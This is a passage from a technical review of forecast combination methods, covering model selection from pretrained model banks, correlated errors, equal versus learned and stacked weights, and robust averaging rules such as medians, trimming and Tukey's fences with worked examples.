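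For a new task, the same network makes a profile of the series to be forecast. ZooCast then ranks the models by how similar their profiles are to that of the series and averages the forecasts of the top three or five with equal weights. If the task contains several related series, each one votes for three models. Adding a newly released model to the bank requires only one more profile.

The researchers tested a bank of 13 models on the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Lower values are better in both columns:

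| Forecast | sMAPE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, Sundial | 43.0% | 4.85 |
| Average of all 13 models | 44.5% | 5.06 |
| Average of ZooCast's top 3 | 43.7% | 3.69 |
| Average of ZooCast's top 5 | 43.1% | 3.16 |

ZooCast's top five had by far the best average rank, but Sundial alone had a marginally lower sMAPE. The selected combinations were therefore more consistent across tasks than Sundial, but not more accurate on average. The plain average of all 13 models was a weak baseline, partly because the bank contained only five families in different sizes. VisionTS, the least accurate family, was included in three sizes and so received 3/13 of the weight.

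Running all 13 models on every task took 88,024 seconds. ZooCast took about 4,100 seconds, including the time to make the profiles. But the paper's formula for running time counts only one forecasting model per task, so averaging three or five models' forecasts would take longer.

Other methods in the survey choose or weight models differently. TimeTic predicts how accurate each model would be after further training on the target data, which is useful if the forecaster plans to retrain the chosen model. Synapse runs several models and weights them by their performance on the recent history of the series. In another system, a large language model evaluates the forecasts and adjusts the weights over several rounds. Xie and colleagues point out that researchers report running time and memory inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which gains justify the extra time and memory. They also warn that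 limited evidence about the target series makes selection less reliable.

### Do pretrained models make the same mistakes?

A bank of pretrained models may be less diverse than the number of developers suggests, because the models' training data overlap. Laglil and colleagues report that the developers of Chronos-2 added data from the training part of GIFT-Eval to the original Chronos corpus, and that Timer-S1 was also trained on the Chronos collection. The model in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) was trained on parts of both the Chronos and the GIFT-Eval data, following the recipe for TiRex-2.

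Pretrained models differ more in design than in training data. According to *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM processes blocks of consecutive values, while Chronos sorts values into a fixed set of bins, like the words of a vocabulary. Such differences should make some errors less alike, but they can't supply patterns missing from every training corpus. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) found in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that a pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy depended strongly on the domains in its training data. Models with the same gaps in their training data are therefore likely to forecast the same series poorly.

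Pretrained models can still differ from the other members of a mixed pool. In the intensive-care pool, Fracarolli and Riezler found that Moirai and TiRex-2 had the least correlated errors of all the trained members. But including them made little difference to the combination, since removing both changed its gain by at most 0.15 percentage points. The researchers did not fit either model to the hospital data, though they could not rule out that the models' partly undisclosed training data included the four public databases.

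Pretrained models can also share a weakness that appears only when the data change. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on series with structural faults, such as disrupted periodic patterns. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had mean squared errors between 0.5 and 0.7 on clean data and above 150 on faulty data, where they were the three worst forecasters. The paper suggests that they rely too heavily on patterns learned in training. A pool of only these three would have had no accurate member on the faulty data. Mean squared error measures only the size of errors, however, so the result does not show whether all three forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

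Large language models built by different companies can still make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure can't be applied to time series forecasting, which is a different task and uses different models.

To isolate the effect of shared data, researchers would have to train the same design on overlapping and on separate corpora and compare the errors. Chroma comes closest to this experiment. Its frequency specialists, which differed in their final training data, made a much better pool than generalists that differed only by random seed. But the specialists were first trained on the same corpus, and the study measured accuracy rather than correlations.

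A forecaster can check whether a pool's members make similar errors, without knowing why, by calculating the correlation between every pair of members' errors on the validation window. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) did this for three pools. In the two that forecast weather and delivery times, almost all the members' errors were highly correlated. The third, which forecast French electricity load, was more varied. One of its most distinctive members, Lag-1, was also one of the simplest, and its errors had low correlations with those of most of the more elaborate models.

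## Should the weights be equal or learned?

Equal weighting gives every method the same influence, regardless of how accurate it is or whether its errors resemble those of other methods. Learned weights can account for both, but a forecaster has to estimate them from past errors. If the record of past errors is short, or if the future differs from the past, learned weights can do worse than equal ones.

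### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger solved the ideal case in 1969. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, their errors e₁ and e₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast has weight w and the second 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a U-shaped curve in w. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

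wσ₁² − (1 − w)σ₂² + (1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for w gives the optimal weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If both forecasts are equally accurate, the optimal weight w* is ½ however correlated their errors are. If their errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. For larger pools, calculating the weights requires every error variance and covariance, or 66 numbers for 11 members.

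### When a weight turns negative

If the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.8, the formula gives w* = (4 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33, so the second forecast gets a weight of −0.33. The table compares this with some simpler choices.

| Weights | First forecast | Second forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| First forecast alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
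| Inverse to the variances, ignoring the correlation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.31 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.05 |

A negative weight puts the combination outside the range of the two forecasts. If the first is 106 and the second 100, the combination is 108. This can make sense when the forecasts are highly correlated, according to *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023). Such forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, and the less reliable one, here the second, tends to miss by more. A second forecast 6 units below the first therefore suggests that both are too low, and the gap helps determine how much to correct them.

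The weaker forecast's weight is negative whenever the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here. In a pool of similar methods, the ratio is close to 1, but the correlation may be even closer to 1, so the weight can still be negative.

The weights are also least stable under those conditions. Suppose the errors of two forecasts have a correlation of 0.95. The first forecast should have a weight of 1.38 if the standard deviation of the second's errors is 10% larger, 0.5 if the standard deviations are equal, and −0.38 if the first's is 10% larger. A year of monthly errors is too little to tell these cases apart.

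### Forbidding negative weights

Many forecasters therefore require every weight to be at least zero. In the example, V(w) falls as w rises from 0 to 1.33, so the best permitted value is w = 1, which gives the second forecast no weight. Banning negative weights is thus a form of pruning, even without a separate rule for removing members.

If the variances and correlations were known, banning negative weights could only raise the error variance, and here it raises it from 0.80 to 1.00. Radchenko and colleagues find that the ban helps in practice because it makes the estimated weights vary less from sample to sample. But they see no special reason to set the cut-off at zero, and propose tuning it, which can allow slightly negative weights. In a test on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, the best cut-offs could beat equal weights by over 20% for unemployment, over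 10% for inflation and up to 20% for GDP growth.

*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) describes the ban on negative weights as a way of shrinking the estimated covariances. Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one gives the same result as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances and then applying the ordinary formula. In the example, this means reducing the covariance from 1.6 to 1.0 and the second variance from 4 to 2.8, which lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. This adjustment is sensible if the high correlation was an accident of a short sample, but it wastes information if the correlation was real.

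The second shop, with D left out, shows how easily unrestricted weights can overfit a short history. A's forecasts were 2 units too low every month, B's alternated between 1 and 3 units too low, and C's alternated between 4 and 2 units too high. Because these forecasts are biased, the weights below minimise the mean squared error instead of the variance. The example assumes that C's bias disappears in month five and that the errors of A, B and C are then 2, 1 and 1.

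| Weights | A | B | C | MSE, months 1 to 4 | Error in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Non-negative | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 1.62 |
| Unrestricted | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 |

The unrestricted weights fit the four months perfectly. C's forecast was always 5 units above B's, so 0.4 times the difference added the 2 units by which A's forecast was too low. Once C's forecast matches B's, that correction is zero. The non-negative weights prune B, although B was more accurate than C, and they too do worse than equal weights in month five.

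### The forecast combination puzzle

Results like the one in month five are common. In 2004, Stock and Watson used the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones on real data. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute it to the error in estimating weights from a limited sample, and support this explanation with a small simulation and by re-examining one of Stock and Watson's studies.

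The formula for V(w) makes it possible to calculate how much a wrong weight costs. Writing V* for the lowest possible variance, the same curve is

V(w) = V* + (w − w*)² × var(e₁ − e₂)

Equal weights raise the error variance above its minimum by (½ − w*)² times the variance of e₁ − e₂. An estimated weight that is correct on average and independent of the coming errors raises it, in expectation, by the variance of the weight times the variance of e₁ − e₂. Learned weights beat equal ones only if the standard error of the weight is smaller than the distance between w* and ½. If the optimal weight is 0.55, the standard error must be below 0.05, which takes a lot of data, and the gain is at most 0.0025 times the variance of e₁ − e₂.

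*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) extends the argument to any number of members and finds that estimated weights can bias the combination even when every member is unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts usually depend on the same data. A combination with estimated "optimal" weights may also have a larger error variance than one of its members.

In their simulation, equal weights do better in some cases and learned weights in others. Each value of an artificial series equals φ₁ times the previous value plus φ₂ times the one before that, plus a random shock. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other only the value before it. The researchers estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each pair of φ₁ and φ₂. The table gives the error variances.

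| φ₁ and φ₂ | Average estimate of w* | Equal weights | Weights from variances only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 and −0.7 | 0.27 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first case, the optimal weight is close to one half, and estimating it raises the variance by about 3%. In the last case, one forecast is much better than the other, and the full formula lowers the variance by 16%.

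A standard approximation for regression gives a similar increase in variance. With n independent past errors, each freely estimated weight adds about V*/n. With 30 observations, one weight adds about 3.3% of V*, and the ten free weights in a pool of 11 members would add a third or more. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) notes that the full set of covariances is often impossible to estimate when the history is short relative to the number of forecasters.

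Smith and Wallis therefore support the popular advice to ignore the correlations and weight each member by its accuracy alone. In the simulation, this does almost as well as equal weights when equal weights are best, and it gets most of the gain when they are not. It works less well for the pair with standard deviations 1 and 2, where it keeps 20% of the weight on a forecast that should have none. The variance is then 1.31, compared with 1.00 for the better forecast alone. The advice is safer after pruning, when no remaining member is that much worse than the others.

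### The risk of backing the wrong method

More data reduce estimation error, but they don't help if the methods' relative accuracy changes. In *Our quest for robust time series forecasting at scale*, Tassone and Rohani illustrate the danger with two independent errors of variance 1 and 2. Equal weights give a variance of (1 + 2)/4 = 3/4. The optimal weights, 2/3 on the better forecast and 1/3 on the other, give (4/9) × 1 + (1/9) × 2 = 2/3. If the forecaster mistakes the worse forecast for the better one and reverses these weights, the variance is (1/9) × 1 + (4/9) × 2 = 1.

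Correct weights lower the variance by 1/12, while swapped weights raise it by 1/4, three times as much. A forecaster would therefore have to identify the better method more than three times out of four for unequal weights to lower the variance on average. Unequal weights look more promising when the forecaster's estimates make the weights imprecise but rarely reverse them.

At Google, Tassone and Rohani forecast search queries, video views and other human activity. They doubted that a short validation window could predict which methods would do best later, because habits, products and competitors change. They thought cross-validation didn't solve this, since a method can be overfitted to circumstances that no longer exist. They combined the forecasts with a mean or median after removing outliers, and ignored validation scores.

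The choice between equal and learned weights is partly a judgement about the kind of data. Weights that change over time are another option, but they rely on even fewer observations at each date.

### Stacking on 50 datasets

The best recent evidence for learned weights comes from datasets with many series. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations in total. It included only series at least eight times as long as the forecast horizon.

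The pool contained 11 base models. Three were statistical (seasonal naive, ETS and Theta), five were neural networks, two used gradient-boosted trees, and one was the pretrained Chronos-Bolt. The researchers used default settings throughout. For each dataset they held back five successive validation windows, each as long as the horizon, and retrained the base models before each one. They used the last stretch of every series for the final test.

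The forecasts for the validation windows, together with the actual values, became the training data for the combination methods. This is stacking, and the second model is called a stacker. Of the 33 methods, 31 had a single layer of this kind:

- two simple averages
- selection of the single best model
- three averages with weights based on past performance
- three versions of greedy selection, which adds one member at a time
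- 18 linear stackers, which differ in how far series, forecast steps and quantiles share weights
- four nonlinear stackers, such as gradient-boosted trees that take the members' forecasts as inputs

The other two methods have a further layer. In multi-layer stacking, the 11 base models form the first layer. The second layer has 14 different stackers, each of which combines the base models' forecasts. The third layer uses greedy selection to combine the stackers' outputs. The final method, stacker selection, instead picks the stacker with the best validation score.

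The third layer needs its own validation forecasts, or it would favor stackers that overfit their training data. Bosch and colleagues first trained the stackers on four windows and used them to forecast the fifth. They fitted the third layer to those forecasts, then retrained the stackers on all five windows to include the latest data. Skipping the retraining cut the median extra training time from 720 to 483 seconds, but raised the relative error from 0.945 to 0.950.

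The next table shows the best method of each type. Errors are relative to the median of the base models' forecasts, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. The extra time is the median over the datasets for the quantile forecasts and excludes training the base models.

| Method | Quantile loss | MASE | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 s |
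| Best single model | 1.001 | 1.026 | 2 s |
| Performance-based average | 0.963 | 0.989 | 2 s |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.011 | 1.033 | 27 s |
| Stacker selection | 0.973 | 0.967 | 484 s |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 | 721 s |

Linear stacking took 11 seconds and lowered the quantile loss by 5.3%. Multi-layer stacking took 12 minutes and lowered it by another 0.2 percentage points. Its advantage was larger in MASE, and it had the lowest quantile loss on 20 of the 50 datasets, compared with three for the linear stacker. Whether these gains justify the extra time depends on how often the forecaster has to retrain. Most stackers also need every base model to run for each new forecast, while greedy selection can leave some out.

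The nonlinear stackers show why several stackers can be better than one. They did worse on average than the plain median, but the third layer often selected one of them, LightGBM, because it did very well on particular datasets.

Multi-layer stacking was less reliable where the choice of stacker mattered most. On 39 datasets, most single-layer methods came within 20% of the best score, and multi-layer stacking usually ranked first or second. On the other 11, scores varied widely and multi-layer stacking tended to underperform. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one validation window gives the third layer too little data and that more might help, but they did not test this.

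### Does stacking overturn the puzzle?

Bosch and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the puzzle, but acknowledge that the early studies used small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. Under Smith and Wallis's explanation, results should differ when the data differ this much, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

Sharing weights between series greatly reduces estimation error. Take a retailer with 500 monthly series, a horizon of 12 months and five validation windows. A linear stacker with one weight per model, shared by all the series, can learn its 11 weights from 30,000 outcomes. These outcomes are far from independent, since a public holiday affects many products at once, but they are still much better evidence than the 60 outcomes for a single series. A separate weight for every combination of model, series, month of the horizon and nine quantiles would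 mean estimating 594,000 weights, far more than the number of outcomes.

Economists who forecast GDP do not have 500 parallel series to learn from, and 20 years of quarterly data contain only 80 outcomes. The datasets in the stacking study average about 1,800 series, with roughly 1,200 observations each. Even with this much data, selecting the single best model worked best with one validation window, which suggests that older windows were a poor guide to the test period. Nonlinear stackers gained the most from extra windows, as expected of models with more to estimate. Multi-layer stacking already outperformed the other methods with two windows.

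Equal weights work poorly when some members of the pool are much better than others. The 11 base models ranged from seasonal naive to Chronos-Bolt, which was the strongest. In a further test, the researchers removed the five best models, leaving six. Relative to the median of the smaller pool, the performance-based average then scored 0.994, greedy selection 0.990 and the linear stacker 0.978. These methods had lost most of their advantage, apparently because no outstanding members remained to favour. Multi-layer stacking still scored 0.947, while selecting one model scored 1.058. Equal weights were also a poor choice in the Chroma portfolios, where many specialists were unsuitable for a given task.

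Some features of the study make learned weights look a little better than they would in use. For each type of method, the researchers reported the variant with the best average rank on the test data. That favours types with many variants, and there were 18 linear stackers but only two simple averages. They also ran everything with one random seed. Both simple averages used the whole pool, so part of the benefit of learned weights may come from giving bad members little or no weight. Comparing learned weights with equal weights after pruning would show how much of the benefit comes from this.

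The experiment also did not vary the number or length of the series while holding the pool constant, which would have tested the estimation-error explanation directly. For a single short series and a pool of similar methods, the case for equal weights remains as strong as it was. With hundreds of series and methods of very unequal quality, a forecaster has good reason to learn the weights, preferably starting with a simple linear stacker.

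### Between equal and optimal weights

Forecasters can combine the two approaches by taking λ times the equal weights plus (1 − λ) times the estimated optimal ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for equal weights to be exactly optimal. Each member's error variance plus its covariances with all the other members must come to the same total for every member.

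Equal weights can therefore be optimal even when members differ in accuracy. Suppose two members each have an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each other, while a third has a variance of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.3 with each of them. Each member's variance and covariances add up to 1.8, because the third member's lower covariances offset its higher variance.

Feng and colleagues estimate the optimal weights in one period and choose λ in the next, using the formula for average error minus diversity. They tested the method by forecasting how much more US shares return than Treasury bills, with 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, λ was usually close to 1. The mixture reduced the squared error by up to 5.4% compared with using the historical average as the forecast, although equal weights alone and optimal weights alone each did worse than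 that average. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, versions of the optimal weights did better. The overall gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to December 2024.

Another compromise uses today's forecasts as well as past errors. Su and colleagues choose non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one and minimise an expression such as

Σ wᵢ² (forecast i − centre)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

The first part reduces the weight of forecasts far from the centre of the group. The second keeps the weights close to starting values sᵢ, which depend on past accuracy, and λ controls how strongly these starting values influence the weights.

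The first part can produce bad weights when used alone. In the first shop's month six, D's forecast of 133 pulled the average up to 115. If that average is the centre, C's forecast of 117 is by far the closest and gets 91% of the weight. The combination then misses by 6.3, compared with 5 for equal weights. A record of past accuracy would limit this error, unless C had also been the best method before.

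Su and colleagues tested their method on Walmart sales from the M5 competition and on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants come and go. It outperformed their benchmarks on both datasets and performed consistently well when current forecasts and past accuracy had similar influence. With more forecasters, the method relied more on past accuracy.

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, avoid separate weights by training a neural network to forecast mixtures of models directly, without first fitting the models and then weighting them. They trained it on artificial series, each a mixture of an ARIMA and an exponential smoothing process driven by the same shocks. On real data, the network was competitive with equal weights and sometimes better, though not by a large margin, even though it was designed for this problem.

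### Correcting the combination

A combined forecast that was too low last month may well be too low again, and a forecaster can correct for this without changing the weights. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add half of the combination's last error to its next forecast. In Bates and Granger's original example, forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953, this correction improved accuracy by more than averaging had. The better of the two methods had a mean squared error of 188, their plain average 150, and the corrected average 103.

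They then tested it on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. With 2020 to 2022 left out, adding half the last error to forecasts one quarter ahead lowered the root mean squared error by about 15% for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, but not for inflation. With the pandemic years included, the correction made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse, because it carried each extreme error into the next quarter. Four quarters ahead, even the best correction improved accuracy by only 1% to 3%. The same idea also improved combinations with estimated optimal weights, enough to make poor forecasts competitive.

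Most of the gain depends on knowing the last forecast error before making the next forecast. When economists forecast the next quarter, the official figure for the current one is not yet out. Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing figure with the survey's own estimate of the current quarter, which lowered the error by 5% for unemployment and hardly at all for the other three variables. When they used the latest published figures, the gain for unemployment was 1%. A shop that knows its June sales on the first of July doesn't have this delay.

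## How can wild forecasts be removed without judging past accuracy?

A method with a good record can still produce an absurd forecast, for example when its fitting procedure fails. Weights learned from past errors give little protection, because the forecaster set them before the failure. Some rules ignore past errors and compare only the current forecasts with one another. These rules need no validation window, so they also work for a new method with no record.

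### Four rules and their limits

Suppose five methods forecast next month's sales as 98, 101, 102, 104 and 190 units. The plain mean is 119, which is far from every one of them. Four common rules stay much closer to the main group:

- The median is the middle value, 102. With an even number of forecasts, it is the average of the middle two.
- The trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 102.3.
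- The winsorised mean pulls extreme forecasts in instead of dropping them. Here 98 becomes 101, 190 becomes 104, and the average is 102.4.
- Tukey's fences exclude any forecast below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles. These are 101 and 104 here, so the fences are at 96.5 and 108.5. Only 190 lies outside, and the other four average 101.3.

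Now suppose the method that forecast 104 also fails and forecasts 200.

| Rule | One wild forecast | Two wild forecasts | Wild forecasts it can withstand out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 119 | 138.2 | 0 |
| Median | 102 | 102 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 102.3 | 131 | 1 |
| Winsorised mean, one replaced at each end | 102.4 | 136.8 | 1 |
| Mean within Tukey's fences | 101.3 | 138.2 | 1 |

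The median can withstand wild forecasts as long as they make up less than half the pool. Trimmed and winsorised means can withstand as many wild forecasts at either end as they drop or replace there. Tukey's fences fail once about a quarter of the forecasts are wild in the same direction. In the example, the two wild forecasts raise the third quartile to 190 and the upper fence to 323.5, so the rule excludes neither.

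Fences can also miss a single bad forecast in a small pool. In the first shop's month six, the forecasts were 104, 106, 117 and 133, and D's forecast of 133 raised the upper fence to 144. It would have fallen outside the fence only if it had been above 163. The median of the four forecasts was 111.5, which was 1.5 units above actual sales.

Trimming has a similar problem with small pools. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer give 10% at each end as a typical amount in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*. In a pool of fewer than ten methods, 10% is less than one forecast, so a program that rounds down will remove nothing. ForecastComb trims separately at each point in time, according to its *Trimmed Mean Forecast Combination* page, so January's average may include forecasts from different methods than February's.

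Robust rules such as the median lose some accuracy when no forecast is wild. For ten unbiased members with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.100 and the median 0.138. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variances are 0.820 and 0.828, because neither rule can remove the error that the members share. In a pool of similar methods, the median therefore protects against wild forecasts with little loss of accuracy.

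Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that trimmed and winsorised means were slightly more accurate than the plain mean and had a lower risk of large errors. They suggest trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorising 15% to 45%, with heavier trimming or winsorising when the forecasts differ more.

The median is still used with pretrained models. Garza and Rosillo (2025), in *TimeCopilot*, took the median of forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex and had the best overall result among the publicly reproducible entries on GIFT-Eval. They did not compare it with the mean of the same three forecasts, so the result does not show how much the median itself contributed.

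### Google's automatic system

Tassone and Rohani described in 2017 how their team at Google forecast tens of thousands of time series. The system forecast each series at least weekly, typically 12 to 24 months ahead, and no analyst could check them all. The team mainly aimed to avoid catastrophically bad forecasts.

The pool contained almost any reasonable model the team could find, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta and models of how new products spread. The system first cleaned the data and took out holiday and seasonal effects. It then fitted the models and, for each future week, applied basic sanity checks to the forecasts and took a trimmed mean of those that passed. It had to remove outliers because numerical problems could send a forecast to zero or towards infinity.

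The system ignored validation scores because the team did not trust that past rankings would hold. The approach also made it safer to add new models, since one bad model would do little damage.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* gives some support for caution about training on past accuracy. It compared a plain median of US influenza forecasts with combinations trained on past accuracy over three seasons. A median trained on the previous six weeks did better than the plain one in the first two seasons, sometimes only marginally. It did worse in 2024–25, when hospital admissions changed rapidly and had several peaks. In every season, at least one trained combination beat the plain median, but it was not always the same one.

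Tassone and Rohani say that their combination typically ranked at or near the top when compared with the individual models, but they give detailed results for only one series, electricity demand in Turkey. They forecast 30 months from mid-2006. The weekly forecasts were off by an average of 1.9% until about September 2008, when they became much less accurate, apparently because the global recession reduced demand. Removing outliers protects against a failing model but doesn't help when every model in the pool misses a recession.

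Sanity checks can also rely on logic alone. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many US research teams, rejected any forecast in which a state's cumulative deaths exceeded its population. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) reports that the Hub also rejected forecasts in which cumulative deaths fell, except for small decreases that reflected corrections to the data.

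### Screening the prediction intervals

An unstable model's prediction interval may become extremely wide well before its point forecast looks unusual. Meira, Cyrino Oliveira and Jeon (2021), in *Treating and Pruning*, use this widening to detect unstable models early. Their "treating" method, used when choosing a single exponential smoothing model, compares the upper interval limits of up to 15 variants at every step of the horizon and discards any variant whose limit falls outside Tukey's fences even once. If this would discard every variant, the method removes only those whose limits fall outside most often. The usual procedure then picks one of the remaining variants by its fit to the training data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

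Meira's doctoral thesis, *Getting the most out of the wisdom of the crowds* (de Oliveira, 2020), gives results for 98,830 series from three M competitions. Treating lowered the average MASE by 0.3% to 1.0%, depending on whether the data were monthly, quarterly or yearly, and the interval score by 0.8% to 1.5%.

"Pruning" uses the same test to remove members from a combination. One combination in the thesis finds the best exponential smoothing variant for each of many altered copies of a series. It then applies those variants to the original series and weights each by how many copies it was best for.

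A single variant could ruin this combination. In one monthly M4 series, the last actual value was 3,399, but one variant's upper limit 18 months ahead was about 10²¹. That variant had about 8% of the weight, yet it raised the combination's upper limit to about 10²⁰. Pruning brought the limit down to 13,481, which was still far too high. Across all monthly series, pruning cut the average interval score from 330 billion to 8.3. The average MASE fell only from 0.925 to 0.920, so the benefit came mainly from preventing a few extreme errors.

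Pruning did not help a second combination, which took the median of the interval limits. Its monthly interval score rose slightly, from 8.70 to 8.73, because the median had already limited the effect of extreme values. De Oliveira also found that repeating the pruning three or more times often made forecasts worse.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler screen in their paper on trimming. It checks only the furthest step of the horizon and removes a model if the lower limit of its prediction interval is below the lower fence or the upper limit is above the upper fence. It also removes models whose limits are in the wrong order. The screen missed some unrealistic intervals. On the M4 data, further pruning by validation errors reduced the interval score from 24.7 to 14.3.

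### Trimming probability forecasts

Averaging can make a probability forecast too wide even when every member is sensible. The linear opinion pool, a standard way of combining probability forecasts, averages the probabilities that the members give to each outcome. With equal weights, its variance is

variance of the pool = average member variance + variance of the members' means

The second term is the diversity of the members' central forecasts. It reduces the error of an averaged point forecast, but it widens the pooled distribution. Suppose five methods forecast average sales of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 units, each with a standard deviation of 5.

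| Members kept | Standard deviation of the pool |
|---|---|
| All five | 8.7 |
| 95, 100 and 105 (exterior trimming) | 6.5 |
| 90, 95, 105 and 110 (interior trimming) | 9.4 |

Exterior trimming removes the outermost distributions and narrows the pool. This helps when the pool is underconfident, meaning its intervals are too wide and contain more outcomes than they should. Interior trimming removes the central distributions and widens the pool, which helps when the members are overconfident and their intervals are too narrow. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* introduced exterior trimming because the linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the members' means move apart.

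A single survey can contain both underconfident and overconfident forecasts. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, describe an earlier application of trimming to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which exterior trimming helped with underconfident inflation forecasts and interior trimming helped with overconfident growth forecasts.

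Trimming can also be applied to random forests. Each tree fits its own sample too closely, so the trees' forecasts are scattered and individually overconfident. According to *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, the mean of these forecasts gives intervals that contain too many outcomes, and the median gives intervals that contain too few. A trimmed average lies between the two, and it significantly improved the accuracy of random forests on several known datasets.

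Forecasters can avoid the extra width by averaging quantiles instead of probabilities. In the example, averaging the five methods' forecasts at each quantile level, such as 0.9, gives a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 if all five forecasts are normal. This is too narrow if the methods are overconfident, so trimming can still be useful. For an interval, exterior trimming drops the lowest lower limits and highest upper limits, and interior trimming drops the highest lower limits and lowest upper limits.

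A forecaster cannot choose between exterior and interior trimming from current forecasts alone, because confidence can only be checked against outcomes. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) therefore used past data to set the amount of trimming for 90 methods that forecast extreme losses on the FTSE 100 share index. Across 1,800 forecast dates, the best amount of exterior trimming was mostly above zero, while interior trimming was negligible.

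### When the outlying forecast is right

An outlying forecast may be the only one that reflects a coming change. In the earlier shop example, a price rise cuts sales from 100 to 80 units. Suppose nine variants of exponential smoothing forecast between 98 and 102, and a tree model, which uses the planned price, forecasts 85. The median is 100, and Tukey's fences exclude the tree model's forecast, although it is the only one close to the outcome.

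The nine variants all rely on the same past sales, so their majority is weaker than it looks. The forecaster could first take the median within each family, then average the two results. This gives 92.5, which misses by 12.5 instead of 20. But the tree now has half the weight, so a wild forecast from it would distort the result far more.

A median can also remove useful disagreement. In the second shop, C's forecast was the highest every month and D's the lowest, so the median of all four methods was always the average of A and B. Its mean squared error over the four months was 4.25, compared with 13.06 for the plain mean. Tukey's fences, applied month by month, excluded D in three of the four months and kept C, lowering the error to 1.79. Removing D in every month lowered it to 0.56, but that required knowing D's past errors.

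Real COVID-19 forecasts show the same trade-off. Taylor and Taylor combined up to 36 teams' forecasts of cumulative deaths over 16 weeks in 2020. The table gives the average score of the 95% intervals, in deaths, where lower is better. Each trimming rule removed about a fifth of the forecasts from each end it trimmed.

| Combination | 22 states with few deaths | 25 states with a medium number | 4 worst-hit states and the whole US |
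|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Trimming at both ends of each limit | 95 | 563 | 12,833 |
| Exterior trimming | 127 | 683 | 15,905 |
| Interior trimming | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |

The median was far better than the mean in most states but 15% worse in the hardest-hit group. In that group, even the upper limits of the combined forecasts tended to be too low, so discounting the highest forecasts probably made the median less accurate. However, the group contained only five series, for four states and the national total, which includes those states.

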